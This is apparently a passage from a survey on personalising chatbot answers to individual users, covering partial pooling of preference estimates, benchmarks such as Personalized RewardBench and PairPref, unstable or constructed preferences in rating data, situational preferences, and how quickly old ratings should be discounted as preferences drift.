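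The raters must also differ in which combinations of qualities they prefer. If everyone in the training data who likes warm answers likes long ones to the same degree, the system can learn how much people value warmth and length together, but it can't learn them as separate features. A user who wants warm, short answers will then be hard to serve.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proved a general version of this. Kang measured regret, the total shortfall compared with always giving each user their best answer. If the users' weights together cover every direction in feature space that could change which answer is best, a simple learner that always acts on its current estimate keeps regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the weights miss such a direction, the worst-case regret of any learner in a broad class grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

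Logarithmic growth is slow, so a lack of diversity makes learning less efficient but not impossible. The theorem also concerns the long run. Kang's simulation of continual learning had ten users and 400,000 rounds, or roughly 40,000 choices per user, and regret levelled off within the first half. That supports the theory, but no real user will make that many comparisons. The theorem is more useful for deciding whom to recruit than for predicting what a system can learn from ten answers.

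### Inferring what a user wants from a question

Systems can also try to infer preferences from a user's past questions, which takes no extra effort from the user. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models pick the answer that suits a particular person. They used 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them. The reward models had to identify the first.

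Gemini 3 Flash had the best score in any of the three subject areas, 75.94%. The models had no information about the user, so this score is not evidence of personalisation. They did better than chance because what one user wants overlaps with what most people want. The answers that avoided the user's points were also slightly worse in general. Human raters gave them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, against about 4.9 for the others.

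When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the user's actual list, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. Judging an answer is therefore easy once the system knows what the user wants, and inferring that is most of the difficulty. Adding ten of the user's past questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to predict the list from those questions recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it further.

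Methods designed for personalisation didn't do especially well. Versions of variational preference learning scored between 54% and 71%, depending on the subject, the base model and whether they received a profile. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 69% to 71% without a profile, the best result among the fine-tuned models. The comparison is a little unfair to the personalised methods, which normally learn from a user's repeated choices, because this benchmark has only one question per user. The lists also describe what a user wanted when asking one question, which may have little to do with their lasting tastes.

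### The assumption of fixed preferences

Cai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that Meta Reward Modeling assumes a user's preferences stay the same while the system adapts. They add that existing datasets mostly offer snapshots of preferences, which can't show what happens when those preferences change. The partial pooling formula makes the same assumption, since it treats every answer as a noisy reading of one fixed number.

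If a user's preference changes, the formula can give a worse estimate than the population average. Suppose, for example, that T = 1 and S = 4, and that a user's first 16 answers average 2 points above the population average. Their preference then shifts to 2 points below it, and their next four answers average 2 points below. The average of all 20 answers is still 1.2 points above, and the formula gives it a weight of 0.83, so the estimate is 1 point above the population average. That is 3 points from the user's current preference, while the population average is only 2 points away. Giving older answers less weight would reduce this error, but it would also discard useful evidence about people whose preferences haven't changed.

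The assumption causes trouble even without a lasting change. Suppose a person's preference also varies from day to day, with variance D, and the system collects all n answers in one sitting. More answers average out the noise within the sitting but not the mood of the day, so the correct weight becomes

w = T / (T + D + S/n)

With T = 1, D = 1 and S = 4, sixteen answers from one sitting should get a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.8, and the weight should never exceed 0.5, however many answers the user gives in that sitting. A developer with data from only one sitting per user can't separate D from T. The system then treats passing variation as lasting differences between people and gives each user's answers too much weight.

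## Answers that do not reflect a settled preference

Premise 3 is that what a system has learned about a user still holds when the system uses it. This premise can fail gradually, because the user changes, or from the start, because the user's answer never reflected a lasting preference. Someone who picks the longer of two chatbot replies might have picked the shorter one if asked ten minutes later.

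An answer can fail to reflect a settled preference for several reasons. A person who likes short replies may pick a long one by mistake, which is random error around a real preference. A person with no opinion may pick one anyway because the form requires an answer, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one that the person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. It is real at the time, but a different wording might have led to a different preference. A measurement artefact is an answer caused by the procedure, as when people misread a rating scale or favour the reply they saw last.

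A single answer looks the same in all these cases. Repeating the question can help to tell them apart if some repeats are identical and others change the wording, format or order. The tests in the table largely follow *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Cause | Identical question, asked again | Changed wording, format or order |
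|---|---|---|
| Random error | Mostly the same answer, with occasional slips | Mostly the same answer |
| Non-attitude | Matches about as often as coin flips would | No better than coin flips |
| Constructed preference | Can match well | The answer shifts with the wording or format |
| Measurement artefact | Depends on the flaw | The answer follows the flaw, such as the position of a reply |

### Coin flips in an opinion survey

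The classic evidence for non-attitudes comes from politics. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) analysed a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by flipping a coin.

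Converse found that people's first and second answers predicted their third answers equally well. If opinions had drifted between interviews, the second answers should have predicted the third better. Converse proposed that the public contains one group with fixed opinions and another whose answers are random. If a share s has fixed opinions and everyone else picks one of two answers at random, two answers from the same person match with probability s + (1 − s)/2. A match rate of 0.65 gives s = 0.3, so about 30% of people would have a real opinion on a typical question. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electricity, on which fewer than 20% seemed to have a real opinion. It fitted the other questions a little less well, and Converse put this down to a small number of people who really had changed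 sides.

Random error could produce the same rate of agreement. Suppose everybody favours one side and gives that answer 77% of the time. Two answers from the same person then match about 65% of the time, however far apart the interviews are. Four answers from each person would help distinguish the two explanations, because 26% of people would split their answers two against two if Converse is right, and 18% would if everybody favours a side.

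Converse used other evidence from the interviews to identify people who had shown unprompted concern about a topic. Their answers on that topic were much more stable and began to approach party loyalty in this respect. This also weakens the complaint that the questions were badly written, because the same questions worked well enough for people who cared about the topic.

The two explanations have different consequences for personalisation. If everyone has a preference and sometimes slips, asking each user a few more times will reveal it. If 70% of users have no preference, more questions will only produce more random answers, and it would be more useful to find out which users have one. Non-attitudes may well be rarer with chatbots than in politics, since judging two replies on a screen is a more concrete task than judging foreign aid policy.

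### Preferences that depend on the question

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Participants considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safe bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth nine chips on average.

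When participants chose between a safe bet and a long shot, they split about evenly. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

Nearly all of these reversals favoured the long shot, whereas careless mistakes would go in both directions. Slovic argues that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it only roughly for the odds, while people who choose pay more attention to the odds. In a later experiment, replacing the money with prizes such as cinema passes cut the rate of reversals from 41% to 24%, which fits this explanation because people no longer had a sum of money to start from.

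The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals by designing their experiments around thirteen possible flaws, including the possibility that people might behave differently around psychologists. The reversals remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who rate chatbot replies don't normally face any of these conditions.

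A constructed preference can therefore pass a simple retest. Someone who prices the same bets twice may put a higher price on the long shot both times, and a system trained only on those prices would predict with high confidence, but wrongly, that the person would choose it.

The format may matter for chatbot replies too. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 exchanges from PRISM and had one group read two replies to each, while another group listened to the same words. The same reply had the higher average rating in both groups in only 53 of the 100 cases, about what chance would produce, although the groups agreed more often when one reply was clearly ahead. Because the two groups were made up of different people, this doesn't show that any individual would have switched. Some of the disagreement is also noise, since each reply had only about nine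 raters per group.

In the experiment, people rated the reply they received second about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, an artefact of the order. Randomising the order cancels this out over a large dataset, but not necessarily in one user's profile based on a handful of ratings.

### When people rated the same reply twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They counted prompts as similar at 0.9 or above in PRISM, and at 0.7 or above in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They called ratings inconsistent if one person's scores for two similar prompts differed by at least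 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences in both datasets.

By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median participant was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The PRISM rates are hard to interpret, partly because 54.9% of pairs were inconsistent in a check on a much wider pool of 43,933. Also, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the person rated two different replies and may have had good reason to score them differently.

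Better evidence comes from 44 cases, classified by Ghafouri and colleagues, in which one person gave conflicting scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. PRISM participants did the whole task in about 70 minutes, so a change in their lives or lasting tastes can hardly explain these gaps.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
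|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 |

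The researchers classified each case by judgement, considering the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. For example, the reply about Kanye West could seem either balanced or evasive, so they inferred that a different consideration had come to mind each time. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a very unstable constructed preference can look exactly like a non-attitude. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but this only weakly supports the categories because they used the type of content to decide.

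The other replies on display may also explain the scores of 10, 50 and 100. PRISM participants rated several replies side by side, so the same greeting may have seemed worse beside a warm reply than beside a dull one.

The 57% figure also does not mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers selected these 44 cases because their scores conflicted, and they are a tiny fraction of the ratings in PRISM.

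PluriHarms tested the effect of wording with three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such differences to constructed preferences. This is plausible for the reactor prompts, where the average rating also changed by 15 points with the wording. For a pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people gave ratings that differed by more than 30 points, but the average changed by only about one point. Random error could produce that pattern, and because nobody rated the same wording twice, there is no measure of random error to compare it with.

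Consistency tests also miss differences in how people interpret a question. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can answer consistently while rating different things. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and comparisons between groups to find these differences.

### Filtering out inconsistent people

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing inconsistent raters changes which prompts are judged harmful. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. The half of the participants who varied less rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. In simulations with five raters per prompt, removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

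This suggests that unstable answers may push the verdicts in one direction instead of cancelling out. But the measure doesn't use repeated questions. It counts someone who rates every privacy prompt at 90 as more consistent than someone who carefully distinguishes mild privacy prompts from serious ones, so the filter may have removed some careful raters along with the careless ones. In a more detailed breakdown, using only the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 verdicts and using only the less consistent half flipped 11, so part of the effect may come from changing who is in the pool. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

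### Would a richer noise model be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatments. A non-attitude contains no information about what a person values, so developers should discard it. A constructed preference contains some information, but only for a particular wording. One objection is that developers already know how to model noise, and could add terms for topics and individual questions similar to the reliability number β for each person. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that treating both as noise of different strengths loses the distinction between them, and that standard noise models cope badly with errors that lean in one direction.

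Their data also suggest that a reliability score for each person would miss much of the problem. Inconsistency varied more than four times as much between harm themes as between people. Age, education, politics and the other personal traits they examined predicted almost none of it.

It also matters which choices are wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models after reversing 30% of the choices in a public dataset. Reversing the clearest choices left the models' signal largely intact, while reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. People are probably least consistent on close choices, but even guessing would get about half of them right, so reversing every one exaggerates the damage that real inconsistency would do.

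The objection is partly right. A noise model can account for the effect of wording, or for the chance that a person has no opinion, if the data include suitable repeated items. Without repeats, neither a noise model nor a set of categories can reliably separate these causes. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is feasible for paid raters but far too many for a user who has given only ten answers.

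### A ceiling on prediction

Unreliable answers limit how well any system can predict a user's choices. Suppose that a person picks the reply they really prefer with probability p, independently each time. Two answers to the same question match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 2p² − 2p + 1

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same side 68% of the time. If a person picks the side they prefer with probability p, independently each time, they make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so even a system with perfect knowledge of a person's preferences would predict only about 80% of their individual choices.

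The 80% figure is a best case, because it assumes that people are equally reliable on every question. If Converse's model applied instead, 36% of choices would reflect a fixed preference and 64% would be random, which also gives 68% agreement. A perfect system would predict all of the first group and half of the second, or 68% in total. For a mixture of the two cases, the highest possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%. These figures are rough, because with so few repeats the true agreement rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Participants could also answer "about the same", which the formula does not account for.

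If a similar ceiling applied to PRISM, models that order about 65% of pairs correctly would already be at least halfway from chance to the maximum, and gains of one percentage point would be a little less disappointing.

Personalisation can still be useful when the ceiling is low. If users have real preferences but slip one time in five, a system that knows those preferences can always give them the reply they prefer, even though a fifth of their recorded choices seem to contradict it. If most choices are random, personalisation gains nothing on those, and the system may as well give the shared model's answer. Test-retest agreement can be 68% in both cases, so a developer can't tell from that figure alone how much personalisation could achieve.

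### What ends up in a user's profile

A system that stores its inferences about a user also stores the mistaken ones. Suppose a profile has ten entries, each inferred from a single choice and each with an 80% chance of being right. On average, two entries are wrong, and the chance that all ten are right is only 11%. In the 60/40 example, someone who picks the short answer once has an 86% chance of being a short-answer type if users follow their own preference nine times in ten, but a 73% chance if they follow it eight times in ten.

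Asking a user to make the same choice several times helps when the user has a preference. If each choice matches that preference 80% of the time, the majority of three choices matches it 90% of the time, and the majority of five matches it 94% of the time. However, a user with no preference will still give three matching answers a quarter of the time, and the system may record a preference that doesn't exist. Repeating a question in the same words also can't remove the effect of those words, so repeats should vary the wording, the format and the order of the replies.

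Better questions can also reduce the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest letting people say they are unsure, leaving out small talk, and asking separately about qualities such as accuracy and clarity. If a user answers "no preference", the system has a reason to leave that entry blank.

General instructions may be more stable than individual ratings. *PRISM-X* showed 530 returning participants the instructions they had written for an ideal AI model about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. But people may accept a statement because someone tells them it is theirs. Wu had 50 people choose between replies and explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these cases their explanations didn't mention the swap, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected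 reply. They may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, whereas people probably know their own instructions better. A stricter test would be to have people write their instructions again without seeing the old ones.

PRISM participants' survey answers only weakly matched their choices, which suggests that even stable instructions may not predict choices well. A profile based on a few one-off choices partly reflects noise, so the system should give more weight to the shared model until several answers, collected in different ways, agree.

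## Preferences that vary with the situation and with life events

Some changes in what people choose reflect real differences in what they want, rather than slips or guesses. A situation-dependent preference differs between situations but recurs when the situation does. For example, a user may want two-line answers at work and long ones about gardening at the weekend, year after year. Preference change is a lasting shift in what a person wants, which may happen when a user becomes a parent.

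Either kind of change can make premise 3 fail, because the system learns a preference on one occasion and uses it on another where it doesn't hold. A remedy for one can make the other worse, though. Giving old answers less weight helps with a user whose preferences have changed, but over a winter of work questions it would also make the system lose the gardener's preference for long answers, even though the gardener will want them again in spring.

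### Trait, state and error

Personality psychologists often split a score measured on one occasion into three parts:

score = trait + state + error

The trait is the person's usual level, the state is the difference that the occasion makes, and the error is whatever the measurement gets wrong. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the trait's share of the variance in everybody's scores:

ICC = Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error))

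With variances of 1, 2 and 1, for example, the ICC is 0.25. An ICC of 1 means each person gets the same score every time, and an ICC of 0 means that knowing who somebody is doesn't help predict their score.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, estimated the ICC for psychological traits expressed on Reddit. They took three posts from each of 1,667 users who had written in at least three communities, on subjects from relationships to personal finance. Two programs extracted features from every post, one by matching words against dictionaries and the other by using GPT-4o to look for psychological patterns. GPT-4o then used each set of features to fill in standard questionnaires as if it had written the post, which gave 26 scores for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The ICCs averaged 0.27 and were all between 0.25 and 0.30, so about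 73% of the variance was between posts by the same person.

Harry and colleagues conclude that a person's current state outweighs their stable traits. However, the 73% they attribute to state also includes measurement error, because they estimated the two together. Harry and Feng (2026) acknowledge in a follow-up, *Personas Are Not People*, that the estimate did not remove this error.

There may be a lot of noise to remove, since the two programs' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 across posts. Harry and colleagues attribute this to calibration, but a correlation stays the same if one program's scores are all higher or more spread out. They also point out that, within a single post, the two programs' sets of 26 scores correlated at 0.71 on average. This could happen because most posts get a similar pattern of scores, for example if GPT-4o rates nearly every author higher on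 kindness than on gambling.

Measuring these traits, even perfectly, is not the same as measuring chatbot preferences. Someone who sounds anxious in a support forum and confident in a finance forum might want the same kind of answer in both.

Personalisation could still work if an ICC of 0.27 applied to chatbot preferences. The variance within each person would be 0.73/0.27, or 2.7, times the variance between people. By the partial pooling formula, a user's own average would get half the weight after about three answers, provided that these came from different situations. However, that average describes the user's usual preference, which may be wrong for the request at hand.

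### Storing the situation with the preference

Suppose a user asks half their questions at work and half about a hobby. They choose the short answer 90% of the time at work and the long answer 90% of the time for the hobby. A profile that ignores the situation records an even split, as it would for someone with no preference, and correctly predicts half of the user's choices. A profile with separate entries for work and the hobby correctly predicts 90% of them.

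Repeated choices can distinguish this user from someone who guesses. Two of the user's choices match 82% of the time in the same situation and 18% of the time in different situations. Both figures are 50% for someone who guesses.

The cost of separate entries is that each one rests on fewer answers. Suppose one person's preference varies between situations with variance V, each answer contains noise with variance S, and the user has given n answers in each of k situations. The expected squared errors for a given situation are then

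average for that situation alone: S/n

average over all situations: V(1 − 1/k) + S/(kn)

The overall average contains less noise but misses whatever is particular to the situation. Separate entries have a smaller error than the overall average when n, the number of answers in each situation, is greater than S/V, regardless of how many situations there are. With S = 4 and V = 1, separate entries are more accurate after more than four answers in each situation. With V = 4, two answers in each are enough. As before, a mix does better than either. The system can pull the estimate for each situation towards the person's overall average, and that average towards the population's.

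Harry and Feng divide a person's reaction to a situation into a part that everybody shares and a part particular to that person. The shared part doesn't need a user profile. If nearly everyone wants shorter answers at work, a shared model can learn this from everybody's data. Profile entries about a situation are useful only for people who react to it differently from most others, and nobody has measured how common such differences are in what people want from chatbot answers.

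### Following either of two opposite preferences

A model that serves the same user in different situations must be able to follow opposite preferences, and ordinary training can damage this ability. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, built a dataset of 4,652 dilemmas in which the best choice depends on a value, such as whether someone likes or avoids risk. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on examples from only one side of each conflict. The trained model picked the right option 85% of the time when prompted to follow that side, but only 35% of the time when prompted to follow the opposite side, down from 64% before training.

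The proposed remedy, preference-paired fine-tuning, trains the model on the same dilemma twice, once with each preference and its matching answer. Each training step adds the two prediction errors together, so doing better on one preference while doing worse on the other counts as an improvement only if the total error falls. After this training, the model answered correctly 88% of the time for one preference and 82% for the other.

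Much of the benefit may come from including both sides in the data, rather than from training on them together. Ordinary fine-tuning on both sides reached 85% and 74% with the same model. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning came within about two points of the paired method on this dataset and matched it on a second. The paired method's advantage was much larger with Qwen2.5-7B, where it averaged 75% against 60% for ordinary fine-tuning.

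In these tests, the prompt states which preference to follow. Wang and colleagues also had the model infer the preference from three of a user's past choices. Their abstract mentions a 44.76% improvement in matching individual users, but in their results that figure is an average accuracy. They note that the preferences they use are simple opposites, and that the method doesn't track how a user changes over time.

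### Finding the preference that fits

When the prompt doesn't state the preference, the model has to find it in the user's history. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with users played by a language model. One is a researcher who wants no computer simulations in proofs for Dr Chen, because of past disagreements, but wants computational methods in work with Dr Park. Each simulated user gave feedback on the assistant's answers, hinting at the preference until an answer met that preference.

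Each of the 756 test cases contains eight such conversations and a new request that names the relevant person, place or tool but not the preference. The model had to describe what the user would want. GPT-4o then split the true preference and the model's description into separate points and compared them. The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found 65% of the true points, and 49% of the points it listed were correct.

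When Kim and colleagues removed the irrelevant conversations, these figures rose to 85% and 70%, so picking out the right conversations was a large part of the problem. In 86% of a sample of its worst answers, DeepSeek-R1 took a preference from the wrong context. Writing a suitable answer was comparatively easy. GPT-4o gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers an average of 7.2 out of 10 when Claude had to infer the preference, and 9.6 when the prompt stated it.

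Oddly, eight of the ten models did best in the cases where the user had reversed a preference. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards recent conversations, because in these cases the current preference comes later in the history. This bias helps after a lasting change, but it would hurt the gardener, whose most recent conversations may all be about work.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the users' preferences are invented. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, used choices made by real people. In one of their examples, the same person preferred numbered steps in an answer about lasagne and flowing prose in one about last-minute revision. That is only one choice of each kind, so it could be noise, but their method makes use of such differences if they are real:

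1. Take one of the user's past comparisons and a list of 42 descriptions, such as "concise", "vivid" and "formal".
2. Find three descriptions that, when added to the prompt, most favour the answer the user chose over the one they rejected.
3. Store these three with the prompt.
4. When a new prompt arrives, find the most similar stored prompt and add its three descriptions.

On summaries of Reddit posts, the method with Llama 3.1 8B ordered 65.1% of new pairs correctly, compared with 57.4% for a version that used one set of descriptions for all of a user's prompts. The gap was between 6.5 and 8.8 percentage points on all three models Yu and colleagues tried. They also proved, in a simplified setting, that averaging over all topics leaves an error that more data can't remove. Looking up the topic avoids this error if topics are clearly distinct and each has enough examples.

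This gain is much larger than most of those on real choices so far, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Each run used only ten users. Both datasets can contain several comparisons on the same prompt, and Yu and colleagues split comparisons into training and test sets at random, so the search may sometimes find the identical prompt instead of a similar situation. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from users' individual preferences. If people in general prefer numbered steps in recipes, for example, the stored choices of other users would work as well. Replacing each user's store with somebody else's would test this.

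### Setting a preference aside

Sometimes a stored preference is still true but shouldn't affect the answer. Using it anyway is a form of over-personalisation, which means using information about the user where it makes the answer worse. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested recent models on 1,227 pairs of situations that share the same preference and request, but the preference fits only one situation in each pair. For example, a user who refuses any coffee except hand-poured single-origin coffee asks what to buy at a market. In one situation they have plenty of credit on their wristband, and in the other only enough for the self-serve urn.

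For this task, the models chose from four replies and, separately, wrote their own. The table gives results for four of the eight models, as percentages of pairs.

| Model | Chose a suitable reply in both situations | Wrote a suitable answer in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
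| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

Choosing at random would succeed in 12.5% of pairs, so most models clearly took the situation into account when they had replies to choose from. When they wrote their own answers, they usually applied the preference regardless. For a user with too little credit for hand-poured coffee, Claude Opus 5 chose the reply recommending the cheap urn coffee, but its own answer advised skipping it and going to another shop. A stricter instruction, which explained that a true preference may not apply, helped only partly. With it, GPT-6 Astra applied the preference in both answers in 54% of pairs, down from 71%, and its success rate rose from 17.9% to 26.8%.

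The written results may exaggerate the failure. Another language model, rather than real users, scored the answers, and someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well prefer to go elsewhere. Lu and colleagues also left out pairs in which an answer offered both a personalised and a general option without choosing between them, though such an answer may be the most useful when the situation is unclear. Still, two human annotators who checked 200 pairs from a revised version of the dataset almost always agreed about which situation suited the preference, and a model that applies the preference in both situations nine times in ten can't be distinguishing them very well.

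Storing the situation with each preference solves only part of this problem. If the wristband user has never mentioned running out of credit, the model has no earlier case to look up and has to work out from the new situation that it should set the preference aside.

### Ratings before and after a planned event

Lasting change is harder to study because researchers have to follow the same people over time. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset of 83,024 ratings from 160 people who completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. In every survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were about concrete things, such as food and daily routine, and others were about values, such as risk-taking or making personal sacrifices to help others.

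Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, then chose and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings rose or fell by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). They used this figure to set how often preferences change in a test for dialogue models.

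The 17.5% is a share of events, not of preferences. In the events counted, an average of 2.61 of the six ratings moved by three points or more. These ratings make up about 8% of all the ratings compared. The count excludes events in which only one rating, or all six, moved that far. The result also depends heavily on the threshold.

| Minimum move, in points | Events in which two to five ratings moved at least this far |
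|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% |
| 2 | 45.7% |
| 3 | 17.5% |
| 4 | 6.6% |

Participants chose these preferences as ones the event might affect, so other preferences probably change less often. But the events were planned for the coming fortnight. Bereavement, illness and redundancy are rarely planned, and they may change people more.

### How much of the change could be noise

People also give different ratings when nothing has happened to them. Suppose no preference changed and every rating had the same independent chance of moving by three points or more. A chance of about 13% would be enough for 17.5% of events to count.

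Non-attitudes could produce a chance of that size. Two numbers picked at random from a seven-point scale differ by at least three points 41% of the time. If people had no opinion on just under a third of the items and rated those at random, but rated the rest consistently, about 13% of all ratings would move that far.

Large shifts in ratings tended to occur together, which is some evidence that preferences really changed. The events that counted had an average of 2.61 large shifts, compared with the 2.2 expected if the shifts were independent. This clustering could occur because one experience changed several preferences at once, but also because some participants rated carelessly or had few opinions.

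Participants whose plans fell through would provide a better comparison, because they also rated their six preferences twice, two weeks apart, but without the experience in between. If, for example, 12% of the plans that fell through also met the definition, the experiences would explain only about 5.5 of the 17.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues left cancelled and delayed events out of their main estimate and give no separate rate for them, although the released data include them. The comparison would not be perfect, because whatever led to the cancellation could itself change what someone wants, and people's preferences may start to change while they look forward to an event.

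A third rating would also help, and the dataset has many third ratings because participants continued to rate preferences linked to earlier events. Suppose some people rated something 2 before an event and 6 after it. If the preference changed permanently, their next ratings should average about 6. If it changed only temporarily, they should return to about 2. If it never changed and both ratings were equally noisy, they should average about 4, because the first rating is as likely to be wrong as the second. Converse applied much the same test to political opinions.

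The dataset could also show whether people can anticipate how their preferences will change, because participants predicted their own ratings for each later survey. Li and colleagues cite the theory of projection bias, which holds that people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their current ones. If this is true here, participants' predicted ratings should change less between surveys than their actual ratings. Li and colleagues say the data could be used to test this and to study how stable the 52 preferences are overall, but they report no results for either.

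The results of those analyses will apply most directly to a fairly narrow group, since nearly all the participants were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They may be more practised at rating things than most people, which could make their ratings less noisy than those of ordinary users. The items also concern everyday life, so the dataset can't show how often people change their preferences about the length or tone of a chatbot's answers.

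## Keeping up with a preference that has changed

If a user who has praised short answers for months gives a long one top marks, a system that forgets old ratings quickly will treat this as a new preference, even though the change will often be noise. A slower system will average the new rating with the old ones, so it may keep following a preference the user has dropped. The best rate of forgetting depends on how fast preferences change and how noisy the ratings are.

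### How quickly an old rating should fade

Partial pooling extends easily to a preference that drifts. Let x be the distance between a user's preference and everyone's average. As before, T is its variance between people and S is the variance of the noise in each rating. From one session to the next, a fraction f of the deviation persists and a random shock comes on top:

x (next session) = f × x (this session) + shock

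If the shock has variance (1 − f²)T, the variance between people stays at T. After k sessions, a fraction f^k of the user's original deviation remains. The rest of the user's current preference comes from later shocks, and the old rating contains no information about those.

The best guess at the current preference is the old rating, measured from the average, times a weight. As in any linear prediction, the weight is the covariance between the rating and the current preference, f^k × T, divided by the variance of the rating, T + S:

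weight = f^k × T / (T + S)

At k = 0 this is the partial pooling weight for a single answer. The table uses T = S = 1 and f = 0.9, and compares the expected squared error with that of a system whose weight never fades. Ignoring the rating gives an error of 1.

| Sessions since the rating | Best weight | Error with the best weight | Error if the weight stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
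| 1 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.38 |

As the weight on a user's stated preference decreases, the best guess of what they want moves back towards the average across users, which the shared model would follow anyway. From the seventh session on, a system that never reduces this weight does worse than one that never asked for the user's preference.

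When the user gives a rating every session, newer ratings also displace older ones. In the long run, the best estimate is a weighted average of the latest rating (30%), the previous estimate (63%) and the population average (7%). This rule is the Kalman filter. The expected error settles at 0.30, however long the person remains a user. If the preference were fixed, 30 ratings would reduce the error to 0.03.

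A developer can estimate f from ratings that the same users gave at different times. If ratings one session apart correlate at 0.45 and ratings ten sessions apart at 0.17, f is about 0.9. If the correlation is low but doesn't fall with time, as Converse found for political opinions, the ratings are noisy and f is close to 1. *WASP* (2026) found that reviews and research abstracts by the same person are less similar the further apart they were written. That fits an f below 1, but people also write about different things over time, so it's only weak evidence of changing taste.

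No single f will suit every preference, either. In 77% of the preference histories in the benchmark *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the user keeps returning to the same interest, while in 13% the interest fades. Somebody who was planning a cruise in spring probably doesn't want cruise tips in autumn, yet models tested on the benchmark often revived such expired interests. A preference that returns with the situation, like the gardener's, needs a label rather than a fading weight.

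### Discounting old comparisons in training

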